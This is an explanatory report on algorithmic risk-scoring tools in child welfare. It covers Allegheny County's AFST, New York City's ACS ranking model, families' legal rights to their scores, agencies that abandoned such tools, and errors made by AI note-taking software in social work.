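The county stops Ruth at the second step, because it doesn't let families or their lawyers know their scores. Frank recalled that a judge once demanded to know a family's score. The county resisted, saying it didn't want the number to influence the case. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who worked as a therapist for the county's child-welfare contractors, could see the original report and the screening decision but never the tool. When Biddle asked why families had been referred, officials asked what that had to do with the present.

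Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, told the Associated Press that it planned to share scores with families if it adopted the tool, and one of its managers said it would be unethical not to. Douglas County, also in Colorado, said it would give scores to families who asked. Yet in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, published more than a year later, an ACLU lawyer said the organisation knew of no agency that told investigated parents or their lawyers the score. Both the lawyer's statement and Douglas County's could be true, because parents who don't know a score exists won't ask for it.

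Even if the county gave Ruth the 18, she would still need to know where it came from. The AFST is a regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to explain, though Bruce Noel, who oversaw the county's screeners, told the Associated Press that the tool's complexity was one reason to hesitate about sharing scores. With the usual formula, if a child's weighted records add up to s, the chance of removal is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose Leah's total is −1.0, which gives a 27% chance of removal, and her year in foster care added 0.9 to it. Without that year, the total would be −1.9 and the chance 13%. The county could print the few largest contributions for any family. The list would need some care, because LASSO often keeps only one of several overlapping items, so a listed item may partly reflect others that were left out.

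If the list contained a mistake, Ruth would find no procedure for correcting it when she reached the fourth step. The ACLU's audit found no mechanism for amending past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds the ACLU. The software fault produced wrong scores for more than two years, and a family whose score was too high had no chance of noticing, although its members knew their own history better than anyone.

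Correcting factual errors can't fix every damaging record. If a resentful neighbour makes three false reports about a parent, the county's record of three referrals is still accurate. The parent would need the county to delete or discount reports found to be false, which is a decision about how the model should treat them.

As for the fifth step, the supervisor can override the score, but does so before Ruth knows that anything is happening. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told the Associated Press that if a case goes to court, there are lawyers on both sides, a judge and evidence. That is a safeguard against a wrongful removal, but it does little about a needless investigation, which is over by then. Most investigations never lead to a removal that a judge would have to approve. Brian Chor, a child-welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, disagreed with Dalton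 for a similar reason, saying that a child's chance of removal rises once the hotline and an investigator are involved.

### The complaint to the Justice Department

A family that wants a remedy has to look outside the screening process, as one Pittsburgh couple did. In the fall of 2021, Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to an emergency room on their doctor's advice because she was refusing her bottles and seemed dehydrated. The county took custody of her. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which can affect memory, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. They wondered whether their disabilities had counted against them.

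According to Frank, who later represented Andrew Hackney, the couple asked their caseworker how to get their daughter back and were told that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk." This contradicts the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which says no caseworker ever sees the score. Frank was repeating the clients' account, and the caseworker may have meant some other assessment. A score also may not have affected the case, since a hospital's report about a badly dehydrated baby would probably have led to an investigation anyway. The Hackneys had no way to find out. Youth Today reported that neither the county nor the developers had ever explained which variables the tool might have used to assess them.

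Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars public bodies from using screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, disagreed, writing to the magazine that every child-welfare risk assessment she knew of, manual or automated, considers parents' mental health and substance use. The county told Fortune (2023) that it used data linked to disabilities because they help predict removal. But if agencies are too quick to remove children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal whether or not the children were in danger.

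Justice Department lawyers contacted Frank about cases involving disabled parents. Frank then filed a complaint for the Hackneys with the department's Civil Rights Division, and filed or helped with complaints for two other families, one involving mental illness and the other recovery from addiction. Frank says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023, and the Associated Press also says its reporting led to a civil rights investigation. Shortly before the reported opening, the county told Fortune that it had not heard from the department. Its spokesman later told ABC 17 News that the county doesn't comment on legal matters. Neither the county nor the department appears to have announced an outcome, so the investigation doesn't show whether the AFST complies with the law.

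A federal inquiry is also a poor remedy for one family, even if it succeeds. In July 2023, almost two years after losing custody, the Hackneys were seeing their daughter for seven hours a week, four of them supervised. The judge's next hearing was postponed from October to January.

### New York City's hidden ranking

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a model later, on the tenth day of an investigation. The model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Like the AFST, it ranks each case by the child with the highest estimate. A quality assurance unit then reviews the highest-ranked cases, about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

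ACS has used the model since May 2018, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from an internal audit that reporters obtained through a records request. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) found that the model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls ACS had received about a child. The model did not use race as an input, but the auditors acknowledged that location could partly stand in for it.

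The Markup reported that ACS built the model on cases from 2013 and 2014. According to the city's newer disclosure, ACS has since retrained it on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022, with about 815,000 records for training and 205,000 for testing. ACS has also extended the model to cases in a separate programme, Collaborative Assessment, Response, Engagement & Support (CARES). The disclosure describes the inputs only as ACS's own records of past and present child-welfare involvement. Those records may include the mother's age and the neighbourhood, so it is unclear whether the model still uses either.

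The consequences for a family are also unclear. The city says that the model only selects cases for review, and that reviewers make sure the field office fills any gaps they find in the investigation. The Markup reports that a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview relatives, contact teachers or consult the agency's lawyers. The two accounts are compatible, but a parent whose child's teacher gets a call from ACS would probably see the review as more than a paperwork check. The extra review could also help a family, for instance if a specialist notices that an investigator has ignored evidence in the parents' favour.

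Nobody knows which happens more often. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that the agency hadn't studied how the review affects cases and that an experiment to find out wasn't feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because Northampton County ran a randomised trial of scores at the same stage. ACS could also study the effect without randomising. Because it has room for only 3,000 reviews, it could compare families just above the cutoff with families just below it, whose estimated risks are almost the same.

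The auditors concluded that the model found past cases of severe harm better than ACS's older criteria, such as whether the child was under one. They also wrote that its predictions about individual cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. Most of the families it selects are therefore false positives by the model's own measure. ACS doesn't tell these families, their lawyers or their caseworkers that the model selected them. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing in the documents ACS hands over in court cases even implies the use of such a tool. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports ACS's argument that public oversight is unnecessary because its algorithms prioritise cases for staff and don't make final decisions. By that argument, public oversight would also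 be unnecessary for the AFST and almost any other tool that leaves the final decision to a person.

By March 2026 ACS had six algorithmic tools. One, introduced in February 2025, ranks families receiving preventive services so that senior staff can decide which planning meetings need an ACS specialist. The city lists "Supporting Family Voice in Decision-Making" as one of the tool's purposes, but describes a ranked list that staff receive each month and doesn't mention sending anything to the families. Families would presumably find it easier to speak up about their risk if they knew ACS had estimated it.

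Max (2026), in *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports*, writes that Katie Valdez's former partner pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. According to Valdez's lawsuit, caseworkers visited dozens of times between August 2023 and September 2024, although a supervisor suspected from the first investigation that the call was malicious. ACS replied that state law requires it to assess the home after every report. The case isn't about the model, but if the model still uses calls about a child as an input, the false reports would have made Valdez's household look more dangerous, and a parent who doesn't know that can't ask ACS to disregard them.

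Several proposals would give New York parents more information, though most don't concern scores:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act (state) | Require civil rights audits, tell people when an agency uses an automated tool on them, and let them contest the decision | A proposal when The Markup described it in May 2025 |
| Senate Bill 551 (state) | Make investigators tell parents their rights aloud and in writing | In committee since January 2026 |
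| Introduction 466 (city) | Give parents a multilingual form about their rights when an investigation starts | Introduced in January 2026 and laid over in committee |
| Assembly Bill 8272 (state) | Give parents a right to a lawyer before any court case | Died in committee by June 2026 |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the social services law* (2025) is the text of Senate Bill 551, and LegiList's *S 551* tracks its progress. The other two entries come from the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 466* (2026) and the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Bill to create pre-petition right to counsel for parents dies in Committee* (2026). A parent is in a much better position if she knows she can refuse to let a caseworker in, or if she has a lawyer from the first day, but only the Digital Fairness Act would clearly tell her about the ranking.

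### What parents say, and the county's reply

*Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York. Only two had heard of the algorithms used by the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), and none knew that the agency used their information to calculate a risk score. Parents described signing medical release forms while in an emergency room or a hospital bed, or to make a caseworker leave. One mother went to the police to report that her child's father had assaulted her, and ACS arrived that night and told her to undress her baby. She later learned about the algorithms from the interviewer.

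For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown and colleagues held workshops on predictive tools with 83 people, including families with child-welfare cases, agency staff and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system. The researchers, who included two of the AFST's developers, thought more openness could reduce it. In 2022, Stapleton, who also worked on the simulation of the AFST deciding alone, led a study of seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and nonprofit administrators. Their responses were negative overall, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They worried about surveillance and racial bias, wanted affected families to have more say, and thought the money for such tools would do more good if it went to families.

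None of these studies used a representative sample, and parents who agree to talk to a researcher may be angrier than most. But all of the studies found that people object to a system that collects their information and tells them little about how it uses it, and that finding doesn't require a large sample.

The county replies that perceived effects often differ from actual ones. It describes the concerns in Stapleton's groups as apparently unjustified, and notes that nobody showed the participants evidence of the AFST reducing racial gaps. This is a fair point about some beliefs. A participant who assumed the tool must widen the racial gap in investigations would have been wrong, on the best evidence now available.

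However, the evidence has changed more than the county's reply suggests. In April 2022, the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity." Showing that analysis to a discussion group at the time would have confirmed the participants' doubts. Two years later, the county cited a 2023 draft in which Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a 46% reduction in the screening gap. Their estimate in the 2026 version is 31%. The county also cited the Colorado trial for a 56% reduction in the racial gap in hospital visits, but the current version of that research finds no statistically significant reduction.

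Many of the objections are about what the county should do rather than what effects the tool will have. A parent who thinks the county should spend the money on rent assistance, or shouldn't use treatment records at all, could accept every figure in the evaluations and still object. The county calls transparency the most important principle in introducing such technology, but none of the improvements it lists would let a family see its own score. Most are for screeners, such as better training and clearer displays of risk.

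### What the law requires

The US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats a parent's care of a child as part of that liberty. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court set out how to decide what process someone is due. A judge weighs the person's interest, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

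Due process protects parents most when the state wants to separate a family. Under *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the state must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence before it can permanently end parental rights. Courts don't generally require notice or a hearing before an agency opens an investigation, which is the decision the AFST informs. Ruth could argue that telling her the score afterwards would cost the county little and might reveal errors nobody else can see. The county could answer that she lost nothing through the score itself, because a person made the decision and a judge would have to approve any removal. The county would probably win at the screening stage.

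A score that reached the courtroom would be harder to keep secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score in criminal sentencing even though the company kept its formula secret. However, the defendant had seen his score and could check some of the facts behind it, and the court required written warnings about the tool's limits. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that secret performance scores denied them due process because they couldn't verify the results. Neither case involved child protection, but both suggest that American judges are more troubled when a person can't check a score than when a formula merely contributes to a decision.

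Trail (2024), a former foster-care lawyer, argues in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* that court rules already entitle parents to their scores. Through a process called discovery, parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant information from each other. Trail contends that a parent's lawyer has a professional duty to ask for any risk score and that agencies have no obvious legal ground for refusing. The county could reply that a score the investigator never saw is irrelevant to whether a child should be removed. That reply fails if the family argues that the investigation should never have begun, or that someone on the case did know the score. But discovery is available only in a court case, so it can't help most families whom an agency investigates without taking further action.

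European law gives people more rights, at least on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers child-welfare agencies and lets people see the data an organisation holds on them and have errors corrected. Article 22 restricts decisions that have serious effects and rest solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, it must provide safeguards, which normally include human review and a chance to contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Families could use that ruling to argue that Article 22 covers a European version of Allegheny's high-risk protocol even if screeners made the final decisions, though frequent overrides would help the agency's defence. In 2025 the court added that people subject to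 automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. National laws can limit these rights to protect other people, including children.

The EU's AI Act may offer families only limited help. People affected by certain decisions involving high-risk AI can demand an explanation of the system's role, and agencies must tell people when they use such systems to help make decisions about them. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention child-protection screening. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services. A model used to decide which families to offer help might fall under that entry, but one used to decide which families to investigate probably wouldn't. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November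 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on some kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers unfavourable treatment based on people's behaviour in an unrelated context, so a parent might invoke it if an old jail record counted against them, but the Act's preamble exempts lawful evaluations for a specific purpose.

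### The case for withholding scores

The strongest reason to hide a score is that people who see it may give it too much weight. Trail tested this in an online experiment with lawyers, judges and law students who had experience in child welfare or juvenile law. The participants read two neglect cases, adapted from real disputes in Texas, about Jonas, ten, and Carlos, five. They rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to order state custody, order a foster home, or leave the child with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and answered the same questions again.

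| Change compared with a low score | Jonas: medium, high | Carlos: medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| State custody | +0.29, +0.61 | +0.37, +0.79 |
| Foster home | +0.17 (not significant), +0.72 | +0.35, +0.78 |
| Staying with his mother | −0.31, −0.88 | −0.31, −0.78 |

Participants' first answers were still the best predictor of their second, but a high score moved their answers more than half a point towards removal on every question. A shift of that size could change whether a child is removed in a close case. Participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed.

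Trail also concludes that even a medium score makes lawyers more likely to favour removal. The comparison doesn't establish this, because everyone saw a score, and the difference may have arisen because the low score reassured people rather than because the medium score worried them. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a score in other ways too. Trail told participants that the model was 90% accurate, which is not true of any tool described here, and asked them to reconsider "given the new predictive risk modeling score", which suggests that they should. No opposing lawyer pointed out the score's weaknesses. Only 10 of the roughly 250 participants were judges.

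Changing one's mind because of a score can be reasonable, and a judge would be foolish to ignore a model that really was 90% accurate. But a judge who has read about Leah's year in foster care, and then sees a score of 18 that comes largely from that year, may count the same facts twice by treating the score as further evidence against the household. The experiment somewhat supports the county's decision to keep scores away from investigators and judges, who can look at the underlying facts for themselves.

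The argument for keeping scores out of court is a much weaker reason to keep them from families. Trail concludes nearly the opposite, that lawyers and judges must both consider a score once an agency has used it. But a court could let the parents' lawyer see the score and forbid the agency to use it as evidence unless the parents raised it first. Courts treat settlement offers similarly. Both sides know what was offered, but they generally can't use the offers to prove who was right.

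Privacy is a more serious obstacle. People who report abuse need protection from retaliation, and a family that learned about an earlier, closed report might guess who made it. That is a good reason not to notify every family whose referral the county closes, especially if an abuser might blame the child for talking. Confidentiality matters even more in New York, where, Max reports, a state law signed in December 2025 requires hotline callers to give their names and contact details, which the state keeps confidential. But a county can tell a family that past reports raised its score without identifying the callers, and a family that has had an investigator in its home already knows that somebody called.

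The household rule also creates a privacy problem. To explain the score of 18 fully, the county would have to tell Ruth about Leah's time in foster care, and perhaps about a jail record or psychiatric treatment that Mark has never mentioned. It could instead give each adult their own records and tell Ruth only that the highest score came from someone else's history. This explanation would be incomplete, but she would learn that the score wasn't based mainly on how she looks after Owen.

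Dalton raised a different objection, telling the Associated Press that giving parents their scores might discourage them from seeking services. If parents would avoid treatment if they knew it could raise their score, the county is relying on their ignorance to keep them in treatment. That is as much a reason to reconsider whether treatment records belong in the model as it is a reason for secrecy.

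Withholding scores also works only if it applies to everyone. Frank remembers hearing a social worker discuss a mother's risk score in court around 2018, in a case that ended in foster care. County officials said they couldn't imagine how a score could have come up in court. Frank has never been able to find out whether or how the score affected the outcome.

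## Tools that were abandoned or stopped

Allegheny County has kept the AFST through a critical audit, a press investigation and a complaint to the Justice Department. Other agencies have dropped their tools, some after years of use and some before any worker saw a score. Nearly all the research on predictive risk models comes from places that kept one long enough for someone to study it, so the abandoned tools are a useful check on that research.

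| Place and date | What the tool estimated | Who stopped it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2017 | A reported child's risk of death or severe injury | The head of the state agency | Work on linking case records |
| Hackney, London, 2019 | Which children were most at risk of abuse or neglect | The borough council | Social workers' usual practice |
| Japan, 2024 | Whether a child needed temporary custody | The national children's agency | Software to transcribe and summarise interviews |
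| Oregon, 2022 | The risk to children reported to the hotline | The state agency | A manual tool, Structured Decision Making |
| Gladsaxe, Denmark, 2019 | Which children were vulnerable | The municipality, after regulators refused permission | A university research project |
| New Zealand, 2014 | A newborn's risk of maltreatment | The minister | Tests on old cases |

### Tools that predicted poorly

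Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool the nonprofit Eckerd Connects built in Florida to find the reported children most at risk of serious harm or death, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. Beverly Walker, who ran Illinois's child-welfare agency, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The software had given 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury and 369 a 100% probability, according to Gizmodo. It had not flagged two children under the age of two who died after several abuse allegations.

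If the 90% figures had been real probabilities, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injuries. Eckerd Connects replied that a score only measured how closely a case resembled past cases of death or severe harm, and conceded that the wording on the state's computer system was confusing. It added that the 4,100 were less than 3% of the cases it had analysed, which is a reasonable share to review again. But a caseworker who sees "100 percent" beside a child's name can't know that it only means the case resembles earlier ones, and after enough false alarms will probably stop paying attention.

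The two deaths are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because deaths are so rare that even a useful model will miss many of them. In the Colorado test on severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents, nearly three quarters of the children had not scored 19 or 20 beforehand. Neither Walker nor Eckerd gave the share of all deaths and serious injuries that the Illinois model flagged, which is needed to judge it.

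The state's records were clearly part of the problem. The Associated Press, citing the Chicago Tribune, reported data-entry errors in two of the missed cases. The software also failed to link many children's investigations to cases about their siblings or other adults in the home. In Owen's household, a fault like that would hide Leah's year in foster care. Eckerd blamed the agency's data for the poor results. Seven other states were still using versions of Eckerd's program. Illinois began fixing how it indexes and links investigations, and considered asking for a change in the law so it could keep records of unproven allegations. Those records would give screeners more history, but they would also preserve false reports, such as those made by a resentful neighbour.

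Hackney dropped a pilot of software that gave social workers very little new information. The software, Xantura's Early Help Profiling System, combined records of problems such as school exclusions, truancy, youth offending and domestic abuse. London Councils' *Venture Spotlight* had promoted it as "the answer" to finding vulnerable children. According to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019), it found seven children who could benefit from early help and who were previously unknown to the council. IT Pro had earlier reported that the system had flagged 350 families. If the two counts are comparable, about one alert in 50 identified a child the council had not known about.

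The council paid Xantura £361,400 over four years, more than £50,000 for each of the seven children, though some of the money may have been for other work. The council ended the pilot because the data were more limited than expected and uneven in quality. A test on past records might not have shown how little the tool would add, because a model can rank families accurately and still be useless if social workers already know the families it ranks highest.

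Hackney is also the clearest case of vendor secrecy. The council didn't tell families that it was using their records, arguing that telling them could prejudice the process. It refused to describe the datasets because Xantura had asked it to treat them as commercially sensitive, a request the company later dropped. Secrecy made the tool harder to question while it was running, though the council didn't give it as a reason for stopping. Local Liberal Democrats obtained the figure of seven children through freedom of information requests.

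Japan's Children and Families Agency tested its tool before releasing it. The project cost about ¥1 billion from 2021 onwards and was meant to help child consultation centres decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Staff would fill in 91 items about a case, and a model trained on about 5,000 abuse records would return scores from 0 to 100. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reports that senior staff from centres in ten local authorities checked the custody scores for 100 past cases. They thought 41 scores were too low, 13 were too high, and another 8 covered too wide a range to be useful.

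Some of this was due to the form, which left out important signs such as weight loss and recorded whether a child had an injury but not how bad it was. Outside experts advised that adding items would take staff too long. The agency postponed the release because it concluded that few centres would use the tool and that it might lead to wrong decisions. The agency now wants a model that learns from written case notes, and in the meantime it has budgeted for software that transcribes and summarises interviews and telephone calls. The Children and Families Agency's *Japanese Government Procurement* (2026) invited bids for work that includes setting up nationwide AI tools at the centres by March 2027.

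Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, reported that the tool was incorrect in about 60% of cases. The test measured how often managers disagreed with the score, which is not quite the same as how often the score was wrong. The Douglas County transcripts show how readily experienced staff can explain away a high score. Still, the managers judged three times as many scores too low as too high, and an inexperienced worker might leave a child in danger at home because of a low score. The agency was probably right to hold the tool back.

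### Racial concerns in Oregon and California

Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool modelled on the AFST in 2018 and dropped it in 2022 over concerns about its effect on Black families. It had also paused a pilot algorithm for deciding when foster children could go home, and had explored three others, including one to predict deaths and severe injuries. The Associated Press reported in a 2022 investigation that the state's child-welfare agency was about to hire its eighth director in six years. Such turnover can end a project whatever its results, because each new director inherits a tool that someone else chose.

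California spent $195,273 on a two-year grant to develop a model with Putnam-Hornstein's team, but stopped before it had a working tool. The state had looked into how the model might affect racial equity, and its spokesman told the Associated Press that "these findings" were the reason it stopped, but gave no figures. Los Angeles County later piloted a related tool from the same developers. In the city of Lancaster, Black children made up 22% of the child population but were the subject of nearly half of the investigations that the tool flagged in its first few months. This doesn't show whether the tool made the disparity worse, because it only ranks families already under investigation. Showing that would require comparing the share of Black children in flagged investigations with their share in all the investigations the tool ranked.

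Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* argues that press coverage and groups such as the ACLU, more than evidence, may be pushing governments to abandon these tools. It says the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times misrepresented the simulation by Cheng and colleagues, which measured what the AFST would do without workers. The timing in Oregon fits this account, because the state dropped its tool within months of the Associated Press's investigation of the AFST. Hackney and Japan don't fit it, because officials there gave practical reasons for stopping.

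Oregon's worry was reasonable in 2022, because the best evidence that a screening tool can narrow the racial gap came later, from Allegheny. Even with that evidence, Oregon couldn't have assumed the same result, since its tool, rules and starting gap were different. It could have measured its own tool's effect by comparing decisions before and after 2018, or by hiding the score for a random half of families.

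### Legal refusal and public opposition

Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children early by adding up points for circumstances in the home. According to Eticas Foundation, mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dentist's appointment for 300. Danes reacted with anger and mockery.

AlgorithmWatch reports that the criticism put the model on hold, so Gladsaxe and its partner municipalities couldn't roll it out. In late 2018 the municipality said it had kept working on the algorithm and added data on children who had already received special support and on their families. The data protection authorities then refused permission, and in 2019 the work stopped without further explanation. The refusal was unrelated to accuracy, as even a perfect model would have needed a legal basis for combining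 the records.

The points also made Gladsaxe's model unusually easy to attack. Anyone can see that 300 points for a missed dental appointment is a judgment about parents, and disagree with it. The AFST's weights are similar judgments, but a resident would have to read a technical report to find them. The public may therefore be quicker to reject a crude tool it can understand than a better one it can't, and a lack of outcry is poor evidence that people accept a tool.

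New Zealand stopped a study of its screening tool before caseworkers used it. In November 2014, officials proposed to score all the roughly 60,000 babies born in 2015 and check two years later which had come to the authorities' attention. An early version of the model had done fairly well on old records, with an AUC of 0.76. Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development, wrote on the briefing paper "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and ordered the work to stop.

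According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Tolley thought officials meant to watch high-risk babies for two years without helping them. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* states that agencies would have responded to every report as usual. Dare, who had written the model's ethical review, agreed and complained that politics had won. But Tolley's concern had some basis, because the briefing paper itself warned that information about a very high-risk child might sit in the system without anyone acting on it, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). Even Vaithianathan, whose team had developed the model, objected to waiting and watching, and asked how anyone would explain to the public that officials had known a child was at high risk from birth.

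Because nobody would have acted on the scores, the study would have avoided the problem in Northampton County, where a score can help bring about the outcome it predicts. The ministry could have kept that advantage without the ethical difficulty by saving a copy of each baby's records at birth and calculating the scores only after two years. No official would then have had a warning during those two years and failed to act on it.

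Some opponents had objections that no result from the study could have answered. McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* describes two scientific reviews that the ministry commissioned to give its ethics committee opposing views. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, wrote that most of the 1% of children at highest risk would probably never suffer abuse. Pierse also argued that predicting abuse slightly better was of little value while poverty and its effects kept causing it. Aron Shlonsky, a social work professor, supported the study because it could reduce individual bias and direct scarce services, but warned that it would be pointless without effective help for the families it identified.

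The ministry then tested a model for children who had already been reported, with social workers judging cases in a simulated call centre. Oranga Tamariki's *Enhancing intake decision-making for social workers* (2017) reported that existing decisions were right about 60% of the time by the project's own measure, and that the model did about 6 percentage points better on past data. The model also referred more Māori children than staff did, and the researchers didn't know why. Emily Keddell, a social work professor at Otago University, had predicted a similar effect from the earlier model, which New Zealand set aside before the planned study. The results for the new model were fairly encouraging, but VINE's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017) reported that the ministry had made no decision about using it. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude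 that public acceptance, consultation and management seemed to matter more to the outcome than how well the tool predicted.

### What these cases reveal, and what they leave out

Of the seven agencies, only Hackney and Japan's Children and Families Agency clearly tested a tool and stopped because it was inadequate. Illinois responded to failures in live cases but gave no error rate. Oregon and California acted on concern about race, Gladsaxe lost a legal argument, and New Zealand's minister rejected the method of testing. Not all seven cases, then, are proof that predictive models don't work.

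The tools that were abandoned or stopped reveal faults that the randomised trials were unlikely to find. The trials took place in counties that could link their records and had agreed to try a score on real referrals. The trials couldn't show what happens when the software loses track of siblings, when a screen displays a percentage that isn't a probability, or when staff already know every family on the list. Agencies with poor records are more likely to have these problems, and they are also less likely to invite researchers in.

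News reports can also wrongly blame a tool. In 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Mie Prefecture, Japan, where child consultation centres use a different AI tool. Kishimoto and Kudo found that staff had decided in February 2022, more than a year before her death, to leave her at home, and had run the tool the next day. The press emphasised that the tool had given her a "protection rate" of 39%, as if this had led to the decision. The figure meant that centres had taken children into custody in 39% of similar past cases. The official review found that staff had hardly used the tool and recommended that they use it more.

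Even accurate reports of failure can't show how common failure is. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied cancelled government systems for fraud detection, policing, child welfare and other work in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. It found 61, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of systems governments started. For American child welfare, the Associated Press's 2022 investigation cites an ACLU count from around 2021 that found agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered algorithmic tools, and at least 11 had deployed them. The count doesn't show how many of the others tested a tool and found that it didn't work.

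This creates a selection problem in the research. Suppose 20 counties adopt a model, and it helps in 10 and does nothing in the other 10. If six of the successful counties let researchers publish an evaluation, but only one of the unsuccessful ones does, six of the seven published studies will be favourable, although the model helped in only half the counties. This can happen even if every study is honest. The well-studied American counties are also unusual in other ways. Brian Chor, the Chicago researcher, called Allegheny a place "where the stars seem to be aligned" because it has the data, and Dalton told StateScoop that other states hesitate because they fear their own data are poor.

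The selection of favourable results isn't complete. The English research centre published its finding that all its models had failed, and Vaithianathan co-authored a study that found weak, fading effects. News coverage is selective in the opposite direction, because a child's death makes headlines and a tool that saves screeners some time does not. But the two biases don't cancel out, since a newspaper story about one death can't correct an average effect estimated from thousands of referrals in another county.

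Kishimoto and Kudo propose that agencies decide before launch what results would make them stop, and that they record the reasons if a project fails. They are writing about Japan, where they think officials often continue weak projects because cancelling one damages their careers. The proposal would be useful elsewhere too. An agency that promised in advance to publish its results would have to publish the bad ones as well.

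## Language models that judge people outside the conversation

When Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed its risk score, it budgeted for software that transcribes and summarises interviews, which many British councils already have. The software runs on language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Nobody uses these tools to rate how dangerous a family is, so they look less contentious than the AFST. But a two-page record of an hour's visit leaves most of it out, and choosing what to keep involves judging the people described.

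### Notes of a visit

British social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they help, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). They also have extensive records to keep. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studied AI note-taking in 17 local authorities and interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers who used the tools. One product had reached 85 authorities by 2025.

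The institute's Oliver Bruff described the findings in February 2026 at *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes now and then. Several said they paid more attention to families because they no longer had to type during meetings.

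Even social workers who were enthusiastic about the tools had seen errors. One worker quoted in BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* said a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had "at no point" mentioned. The worker caught the error before the note entered the council's system. Other records had the wrong names, or described the weather and the family's pets when the worker wanted to document that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called the tool's way of referring to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

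Small errors of this kind could stay in a family's record for years. Suppose Ruth tells an investigator that she works nights and sleeps when the children are at school, and the summary records that she "sleeps during the day while caring for the children". If the investigator misses the error, the next investigator will read it as something Ruth admitted.

The main safeguard is that the worker reads the draft. Some of Bruff's interviewees spent two minutes on this. Others checked every line and saved no time, so more careful checking reduces the tool's benefit. The check also depends on memory, and a worker who reviews Monday's visit on Friday will miss more errors. None of the social workers said that errors had survived in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work.

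Nobody knows how common the errors are, because councils mostly evaluate the time saved. Parker says councils also have no independent figures comparing the products' accuracy or bias, but that a tool's notes may still be as good as those of an overstretched social worker. That is quite possible, since caseworkers' own forms and notes in the Washington State records, written without AI, often contradicted each other.

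Dumfries and Galloway, a rural Scottish council, reports larger benefits. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that a pilot in an adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council has trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users. Morgan chose the product, and the nine-hour figure is based partly on staff reports, but the council plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time.

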